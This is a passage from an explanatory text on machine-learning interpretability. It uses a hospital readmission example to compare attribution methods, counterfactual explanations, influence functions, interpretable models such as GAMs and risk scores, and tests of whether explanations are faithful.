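The number α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For the readmission formula, we let K and R take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient for kidney disease is 20 + 30R, which rises from 20 for a patient with neither condition to 50 for this patient and averages 35 along the way. The gradient for the recent stay rises from 10 to 40 and averages 25. These averages are the attributions, and they again sum to 60.

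Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both. If the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that is 1, because it alone limits the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. They call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective" but note that their method needs less computation, only 20 to 300 gradient calculations. They also argue that integrated gradients are the only method of their type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved uniqueness under different sets of conditions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

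The baseline matters as much for images as for patient records. Developers often use a black image as the baseline, but a pixel that is already black does not differ from it, so that pixel's attribution is zero however the model uses it. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air around a collapsed lung appears as a dark region.

Heat maps in medical imaging often come from another method, Grad-CAM, which works with regions instead of pixels. Inside an image network, layers of filters respond to patterns such as edges or textures, and each filter produces a small map of where it found its pattern. Grad-CAM takes the maps Aₖ from one late layer and calculates

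heat at a position = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ),

where the weight wₖ is the average gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to map *k*. The program then enlarges the result and lays it over the image. The maximum in the formula hides any region that counted against the diagnosis. The result is also coarse, and unlike Shapley values, the heat does not add up to the prediction. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the left lung learns roughly where the network found support for its diagnosis, but not whether it responded to a shadow, a rib or a label on the film.

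### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, the kind of statement that the EU's highest court later suggested in CK's case, because affected people can use them without understanding the model. To find one, a program holds the model fixed and searches for an altered case *x′* that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′).

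The first term penalises a prediction that is far from the desired output *y′*, and the second penalises distance from the original case *x*. The program raises λ until the prediction is close enough to *y′*. The 2017 article suggests measuring distance by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

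For the readmission patient, the aim is to remove the flag by bringing the risk down to 50% or less. Removing either condition is enough, and changes the patient's data less than removing both would. Neither change gives a risk of exactly 50%, but that doesn't matter if the only aim is to cross the threshold. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore replace the squared term with one that stops penalising a case once its risk is safely past the threshold.

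A single counterfactual leaves a lot out. If the screen shows only that the patient would not have been flagged without kidney disease, the nurse may not realise that the recent stay was just as necessary. Such omissions can also hide discrimination. If an applicant could get a loan only by changing race, the decision depends on race. But a counterfactual that changes only income does not prove that race was irrelevant, as the 2017 article points out.

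Mothilal and colleagues' program, DiCE, therefore searches for several counterfactuals at once and favors sets whose members differ from each other. To measure variety, it fills a table with 1/(1 + distance) for each pair and calculates the table's determinant, which is zero if two counterfactuals are identical. In the readmission example, if one counterfactual removes kidney disease and the other removes the stay, they differ in both entries and score 3/4. If one removes kidney disease and the other removes both, they score only 5/9. DiCE would rank the first pair higher, and that pair is also closer to the patient.

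Changes should also be feasible. A program that alters each input independently might suggest that an applicant get a higher degree and become younger. DiCE lets users hold some inputs constant or limit their range, and it can filter out combinations that break known causal rules. Researchers now measure feasibility separately from whether a counterfactual changes the prediction. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026), for example, reports the share of people who receive at least one feasible option. The readmission patient would not receive one, because last month's hospital stay can't be undone and chronic kidney disease rarely goes away.

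### Why a counterfactual is not advice

Even a feasible change may not help the person who makes it. The counterfactual about the recent stay is true of the formula, which gives 30% when R = 0, but avoiding hospital does not necessarily reduce the risk of needing it. A patient who refused an urgent admission would keep R at 0 and get the lower score, but would be more likely to become seriously ill. Deleting the kidney code from the record would also lower the score without changing the patient's kidney function.

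The formula can predict well without containing any causes. A recent stay may only be a sign of the poor health that leads to readmission, in which case avoiding the stay would not improve the patient's health. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that recommendations should improve the real outcome as well as the prediction. They add that advice that only changes the prediction may stop working when developers refit the model. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) gives the example of job applicants who add certain keywords to their CVs. The keywords may be correlated with being qualified, but adding them does not make an applicant more capable.

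To give advice that works, a developer needs to know how changing an input would affect the actual outcome, which ordinary prediction data may not reveal. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), existing methods typically still aim only to change the prediction. Counterfactuals are better suited to helping someone check a decision. If the screen shows that neither condition alone would have flagged the patient, the nurse knows that the flag depends on both entries being correct.

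### Past cases

Attributions and counterfactuals describe the inputs of the present case, while an example-based explanation shows the user earlier cases that the model treats as similar. The simplest procedure measures the distance between the patient and every past patient, picks the closest few and shows what happened to them. Developers have to choose whether to compare the entries in the records directly or the numbers that those entries produce inside a neural network. The numbers inside the network better reflect which patients are similar to the model.

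In the readmission example, the closest past patients are those who had both conditions. If seven of the ten on the screen came back within a month, the nurse sees a small record of outcomes for similar patients along with the explanation. Ten patients are too few to test the 70% prediction, however, because even if the true rate were exactly 70%, five or fewer out of ten would return about 15% of the time. The nurse might also notice from the records that several of the seven came back for planned treatment, which neither the formula nor a SHAP chart would show.

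Similar cases are not necessarily the ones that shaped the prediction. To find those, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the prediction would change if one case had been missing from the training data. Developers could remove the case and train the model again, but it would take too long to do this for every case. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

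influence of case *z* on test case *t* = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The loss L measures how wrong the model is about a case. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the training case z pulls on the model's parameters, and ∇L(t) shows how the loss on the test case t changes as the parameters change. H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrain the parameters. Dividing the result by the number of training cases and reversing its sign gives the estimated change in the test case's loss if z had been left out of the training data.

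Suppose the developers fitted the readmission formula to records that included 100 patients with both conditions, of whom 70 returned. Removing one patient who returned would change the rate to 69 out of 99 and lower the prediction from 70% to 69.7%. Removing one who did not return would raise it to 70.7%. Patients in the other three groups have no influence on this prediction, because the formula has enough numbers to match each group's rate separately.

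No single record matters much here, but a group of records can. If 40 of the 70 returns were planned appointments, removing them would leave 30 returns among 60 patients, so the prediction would be 50% and the flag would disappear. The 40 individual influences add up to a drop of about 12 points, not 20, because the method treats each removal as a tiny change to an otherwise complete set of data. A developer who suspects a whole category of records would do better to remove it and retrain the model.

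Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. They also found that influential cases differ from similar ones, as some training images of a 7 made the model *less* likely to recognise another 7, which a search for the nearest images would not reveal. For large networks, the main obstacle is H, a table with one entry for every pair of parameters. For the billion-parameter version of Comet, H would have a billion billion entries, so programs use approximations that avoid writing out the full table.

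Most recent work on influence functions concerns language models and is used by developers rather than people deciding individual cases. According to *Influcoder* (2026), developers use such methods to select training data, filter out examples that cause harmful responses and trace claims to the texts that support them. It trains a small model, which needs less computation, to imitate the influence rankings of a large one. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting examples. A high score can also mislead users about why an example was influential. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a training example may score highly because it shares an incidental feature with the case in question. A past patient's record might be influential because it came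 from the same ward or reflects the same coding habits, while a nurse who saw it would naturally look for a medical resemblance.

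## Can a model be built so that its grounds can be read directly?

Developers can build an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one after the fact. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read, like the readmission formula. Some of the first medical decision support systems were also readable, because their developers wrote the rules by hand.

### MYCIN and its rules

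MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to give. It applied if-then rules that its developers collected from medical experts. Each rule had a certainty factor, such as 0.8, that indicated the strength of its conclusion.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN answered a doctor's questions. When the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, for example, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. The printout listed the conditions MYCIN had already established, which were the organism's shape, its staining and its use of oxygen. It then stated that if the infection had also started outside hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY printed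 the rule that needed this family as an input. HOW printed the rule behind an earlier conclusion, or stated that the doctor had entered the fact.

MYCIN kept a record of every rule it tried and translated the rules into English, so the doctor saw the steps it had actually taken. But Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* found that these printouts taught medical students surprisingly little. For example, one rule told MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but the program didn't contain the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor needs to know that reason to judge when to make an exception, such as when a child's life is in danger and no other drug works.

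The certainty factors could also mislead. Clancey found that they generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment, so 0.8 did not simply mean an 80% chance. There was often no medical reason for the order of MYCIN's questions, because the program tried rules in the order the developers had entered them. Under the working definition, doctors could access and understand MYCIN's rules but often couldn't assess them.

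### Risk scores

Most interpretable models now learn from data. A risk score gives points for each fact and converts the total into a risk. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classes such scores as linear models, in which each input adds separately to a sum. The readmission formula can be written as a score with 2 points for kidney disease and 1 for a recent hospital stay.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
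|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of readmission | 10% | 20% | 30% | 70% |

A nurse can add up these points without a computer and see that a mistaken kidney code would take the patient from 3 points to 1. But the first two points each raise the risk by 10 percentage points, while the third raises it by 40.

Many scores also divide measurements into bands. Experts in a pneumonia study split age into ranges such as 73–75 and 76–79, so a patient's score could change on their 76th birthday and then stay the same for four years. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) found that using such bands instead of exact values lowered its model's AUC by about 0.01.

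### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. With terms for pairs of inputs, it has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

E[y] is the expected outcome, here the patient's risk, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much each value of one input, such as age, adds or subtracts. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, and the user sees it as a coloured map. The function g sets the scale. In the readmission formula, g leaves the risk as it is, β₀ is 10, the two single terms are 20K and 10R, and the pair term is 30KR.

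The user can read the patient's value off each graph, and the model adds up these same values. For probabilities, g is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes the values harder to interpret. For example, a contribution of +1 raises a 10% risk to 23%, but a 50% risk to 73%.

A curve can also look informative where there are no data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0 because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, yet the graph continued across that range.

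The maps for pairs of inputs can be especially hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that they are often too irregular for a specialist to check against what is known in the field, and restricts each one to a single smooth hill or valley. On bicycle rental data, the restricted model had a prediction error of 66, compared with 49 for a standard additive model with pairs and 100 for one without them. The restriction therefore reduced accuracy, but much less than leaving out the pairs did.

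### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model on the log-odds scale. But another program in the project, which learned readable rules from the data, had found that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia.

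Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A model that predicted a low risk for these patients was therefore correct for those who received this care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that made their risk low.

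The researchers knew several ways to correct what the neural network had learned about asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients. But they decided not to use it because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have appeared to be at low risk because they received more intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see its weight for asthma and change it.

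About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 facts and ten for pairs of facts. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably also learned, without anyone knowing, that chest pain and heart disease lowered the risk.

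An expert can correct the additive model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting asthma from the data and refitting might not be enough, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related entries such as chronic lung disease.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that treated asthma as protective would have scored better on them. A post hoc method such as SHAP might have revealed the pattern in the neural network, but it would not have given the researchers a single term to correct. Even with the readable model, someone had to know enough medicine to recognize that the asthma graph was suspicious.

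The additive model did not lose accuracy in this case. Caruana and colleagues also tested the method on hospital readmission within 30 days, with these AUCs:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single inputs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
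| Boosted trees (each corrects earlier ones) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

### Concept bottleneck and prototype models

An additive model is of little use for an X-ray, because a curve for one pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. A concept bottleneck model instead first predicts concepts that people have named, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. From a knee X-ray, it might predict bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and from those the severity of arthritis. The radiologist can read the predicted concepts, correct one that is wrong and see how the result changes. The first step, from pixels to concepts, usually remains opaque.

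The concepts can carry hidden information. Suppose each concept gets a score from 0 to 1, and the developers train both steps together to predict severity. Patients at a specialist clinic tend to have worse arthritis, and the network can recognise the clinic's X-ray machine. It might then score "narrowed joint" at 0.9 for clinic patients and 0.8 for other patients with the same narrowing, and the second step could use the difference. A radiologist would take 0.8 to mean slightly weaker evidence of narrowing, when the difference reflects where the patient was treated. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes this signal, but it can make the model less accurate, because the model also loses any useful information that isn't in the list of concepts.

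A prototype model compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each diagnosis. A radiologist can see, for example, that the model matched a shadow on the new X-ray with a shadow on an earlier patient's. But the network measures similarity with its internal numbers, so it may match the two shadows because they are equally bright, while the radiologist assumes that their shape matters.

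### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, users cannot know whether a given case is in the other 10%. This objection is strong against explanations that imitate a model, as LIME's do, but weaker against counterfactuals, which can be exactly true of a model without describing all of it.

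Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. For example, three if-then rules based on age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if each has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

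Judges also have to combine a score with facts that the model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see the omission in a readable model. A list of the inputs would also show it, but not how much to adjust the score for it.

A readable model may also help its developers improve it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data led to much larger gains.

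### Images, text and very large models

The argument is weaker for images and text. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but believes developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. For text, a model that adds up a score for each word is easy to read, but it gives "kidney" the same score in "kidney disease" and "no sign of kidney disease". A model that uses the whole sentence is usually much harder to follow.

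Even models made of readable parts can be too large to read. The additive model for readmission has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms for each patient and show the most important first, though as many as a hundred may be relevant. For one patient with a 93% risk, the top four terms were the total number of hospital stays and the numbers in the past year, six months and three months. A stay in the past three months counts in all four, so a nurse who treated them as separate reasons would be misled, and one wrongly recorded stay could affect them all.

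### How much accuracy do interpretable models lose?

For data in tables, the answer has changed since 2018. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets in *TabArena* and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, scored 1,292, compared with 1,569 for the best neural network and 919 for linear models. The 277-point gap between the network and the EBM means the network should win about 83% of their comparisons.

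A win can be very small, so Erickson and colleagues also measured the size of the differences. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's. If the error is 1 minus the AUC, a reduction of that size would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.83. The EBM's score came from several versions of the model combined, which are harder to read than a single version. The best single version scored 1,236.

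Pretrained tabular models have since widened the gap. Developers train these models on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, and the models then make predictions from a hospital's past cases without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its model won at least 80% of comparisons with carefully tuned boosted trees on the same benchmark. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a version of the successor model led the benchmark by September 2026, with a rating of 1,910. In *TabAbax* (2026), the EBM had an average rank of about 65 among roughly 100 methods and settings.

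These averages don't settle which model is best for a particular decision. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared how well ten models identified people who had had a heart attack from the health survey answers of 442,067 Americans. The EBM's AUC was 0.8430 and the best pretrained model's was 0.8440. Removing two inputs that often follow a diagnosis of heart disease, such as a chest scan, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, so the choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model.

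Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the EBM to study an unfairness in its results. At one threshold, it detected 89% of the men's heart attacks but only 75% of the women's. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from 12.8 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of the gap remained because other inputs still carried part of the difference. Also adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced it to about 1 point. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about equally well, and developers can use those with an opaque model too, but with the EBM the researchers could see which terms involved sex.

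Pretrained models do not always predict better than boosted trees on clinical data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than boosted trees on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) but a lower one on MIMIC, a set of hospital records (0.792 against 0.819).

The simplest models can perform much worse than complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compared logistic regression with boosted trees using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression scored 0.701 and boosted trees 0.716 on one dataset, but on another they scored 0.358 and 0.974. A poor result for one interpretable model does not rule out the others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases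 into two groups, so a hospital would need to try several.

The hospital would also need to try an opaque model, which Rudin accepts as a way to find out what accuracy is possible. If the opaque model's AUC is only 0.001 higher, as in the heart attack survey, the hospital has little reason to give up a model its staff can read. If the difference is 0.03, the hospital has to weigh the readable model's extra errors against the mistakes staff might catch by reading it.

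## Do the displayed grounds match what the model used?

Suppose another hospital's tool also gives the patient a 70% risk and lists kidney disease and the recent stay as its reasons, but its model raised the score because the patient was on a ward from which many people return. The nurses in both hospitals see the same screen, and both explanations are plausible, meaning that they look right to a person. Only the first hospital's explanation is also faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the prediction.

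An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. LIME showed that a program identified posts about atheism by the word "Posting". The explanation looked absurd, but it was correct and exposed a fault. A user who trusts only sensible-looking explanations would miss such faults.

Early research on heat maps often mixed up the two properties, judging a map by whether it highlighted the object a person would look at. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network may use different features from those people use, in which case the researcher wrongly accepts the map. Comparing the map with a hand-drawn box around the object is more systematic but has the same weakness. To test faithfulness, researchers have to experiment on the model.

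### Deleting and restoring inputs

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, removing the top ones should change the prediction a lot. A deletion test removes inputs in order of rank and records how fast the prediction's score falls. An insertion test starts with an empty input and restores them in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Two related measures use a fixed set of top inputs. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after removing the set, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only the set. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency value.

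Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these measures can favour opposite explanations. In an example adapted from theirs, a model predicts loan default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points (in log odds) to an applicant's score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The applicant in this example has all four problems.

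| Reason | Fall in score if removed | Score if it is the only problem | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Heavy use of credit | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the bank could name only one reason, the credit history or the heavy use of credit would score best on comprehensiveness, and the missed payments would score best on sufficiency. Both measures describe the model correctly, but an explanation that scores well on one may score badly on the other.

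Deletion also creates inputs unlike those in the model's training data. To delete a region of an X-ray, a program has to put something in its place, such as a black square. The score may then fall because of the square, even if the model had not used the original region. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on the replacement. A claim that one method beat another therefore means little unless the researchers report which replacement they used.

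One remedy, called Remove and Retrain, is to delete the top-ranked inputs from the training data as well and train the model again. The new model has learned to predict without those inputs, but it is not the model that made the prediction. If developers deleted kidney disease, for example, a retrained readmission model might predict just as well by using attendance at the kidney clinic, which the original model ignored. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds that people who need an explanation often can't retrain the model because they have no access to it.

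*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses unfamiliar inputs in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the developers must have trained the model to handle inputs changed in those ways. This gives a deletion test a clear meaning, but a hospital can't add this kind of faithfulness to a model it has already bought, because developers have to plan for it during training.

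An explanation can also get the size of an effect right but its direction wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features. In one of its two setups, the correlation was a modest 0.26 for the size of each feature's effect and about zero for whether the feature pushed the output up or down.

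### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a network that recognises objects in photographs with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. A heat map that reflects what the network learned should change when the weights are replaced.

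Maps based on plain gradients or Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomised.

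A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the wrong answers. These networks could only guess on new images. Integrated gradients still produced maps in which the shape of a handwritten digit was clear, and an analyst might have mistaken them for maps of a working network. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network, also produced maps that looked much like some of the explanations. A radiologist might likewise find a map convincing because it follows the outline of a lung.

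This test can expose an unfaithful method, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that used the network's weights to colour pixels arbitrarily would pass, because its maps would change whenever the weights did.

Whether a method fails the test can also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed several objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained different networks to recognise different objects. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. Its maps highlighted the object the network had to recognise and differed from those of a random network. The original failure still matters to a hospital whose images are more like those in the first test.

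### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can check an explanation more directly if they know what the model uses, so they add an artificial clue to the training data, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray with a certain diagnosis, to make the model learn a shortcut. The model might still not use the clue if the original images are informative enough. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) prevents this by reassigning labels at random, which makes the original features less useful, and then adding a clue that matches the new labels.

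Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained networks to estimate bone age. To test whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to other X-rays and counted how often the prediction switched to "pre-puberty". They classed a network as relying on the tag if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

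They compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a visual similarity measure that gives identical images a score of 1. When the network relied on the tag, the maps from the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But when a normal network saw a tagged X-ray, the maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the network used it. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

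The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three types of explanation. Among those who had been warned, only users of TCAV, a method that scores named concepts such as stripes, clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people can use explanations to confirm a visible shortcut they already suspect, but that explanations are poor at revealing an unknown one.

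Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information may be in the explanations even if people can't see it. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, on images of simple shapes, and then trained a second program to tell from an explanation which kind of network produced it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while the program was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps, depending on the shortcut, and 80% to 89% with influential training examples. On images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to its associated class, the program's accuracy with heat maps fell to between 59% and 69%. Developers could use such a program to screen models, but a signal that people can't see would be of little use to a nurse or radiologist looking at one map.

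Recent planted-shortcut tests have also had mixed results. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in training images and found that its method's maps focused more on the patch as it became more common and the network came to depend on it. In a test on photographs of faces in *Hide and Seek* (2026), one method's scores for real concepts should have fallen as the network switched to the shortcut, but they jumped when every training image contained it.

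*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested attribution methods on text in which neither particular words nor their positions carried any information about the answer. The methods still gave certain words and positions higher scores, so the bias came from the methods.

When researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, they know what an explanation should reveal if the model uses it, which is rare in this field. However, a method that detects a shortcut in a square patch may still miss one spread over the whole image, and real shortcuts in medical records may resemble neither.

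### When explanations disagree

Developers often run several attribution methods on the same prediction and get different answers. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly ignored differences in the numbers because the methods use different scales. Instead, they compared which inputs ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the result. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

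Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the regions scored. LIME and SHAP ranked large regions very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

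In a separate survey, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Conflicting explanations can all be faithful if they answer different questions, as the four scores for kidney disease do in the readmission example. But a nurse normally sees only one explanation and isn't told that another method would have ranked a different entry first. Agreement between explanations doesn't prove that they are faithful, because similar methods can share the same error.

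Explanations can also change when developers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are closely correlated, no overall ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, with every pair in order. Suppose that income and the ratio of debt to income carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next may produce one that relies on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model would then have to change after retraining, so it would not be stable.

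The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It proposes averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable inputs. But the average describes the group of models, and a bank customer may want to know about the one that rejected their application. The theorem concerns rankings for a whole model, so it does not show that an explanation of one customer's score is wrong.

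### Would changing this input change the prediction?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients scores do not, in general, support two inferences that users may draw from them: that a positive score means raising the feature's value would raise the prediction, and that a score of zero means the feature's value makes no difference.

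Two hypothetical models predict readmission from a single blood test. Both predict a 10% risk at a level of 0, which serves as the baseline, and a 70% risk at the patient's level of 6. The scores must add up to the difference between these two predictions, so the blood test, as the only input, gets 60 points in both models. In the first model, the risk rises by 10 points per unit. In the second, it rises by 15 points per unit up to a level of 5, where it reaches 85%, and then falls at the same rate. If the patient's level rose to 6.5, the first model's prediction would rise to 75% and the second's would fall to 62.5%. The nurse can't tell from the score of 60 which model the hospital has.

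The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under the following assumptions:

- The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. If the model simply adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
- The input can take more than a few values, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
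- The model could be any member of a flexible class, which can combine whatever behaviour is in question near the patient's value with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
- The user has only the scores to go on.

Suppose the user wants to tell from the scores whether a higher value would raise or lower the prediction. For any rule they use, there are models for which it does no better than a coin toss. The theorem does not apply to the readmission formula, because K and R can only be yes or no. It also does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear.

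This is a worst-case result, so the scores might still be informative for the models people actually build. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

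One alternative is to change the input and run the model again. A nurse who wants to know what the risk would be at a blood level of 5 needs only one more run. Broader questions take more runs. For example, a program needs about 20,000 to check whether any change of up to 5% in ten pixels of a watermark would move the output by more than 1%. It then detects over 90% of such effects and raises no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. Like a counterfactual explanation, this method shows how the model's output would change, but not how the patient's health would change.

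### High scores for irrelevant inputs

A separate criticism of Shapley values concerns inputs that make no difference to a particular prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example, rescaled here into risks. A model predicts a 60% risk of readmission for every patient who has had surgery. For other patients, it predicts 70% if they live alone and 30% if they do not. One patient has had surgery and lives alone, so the model predicts a 60% risk.

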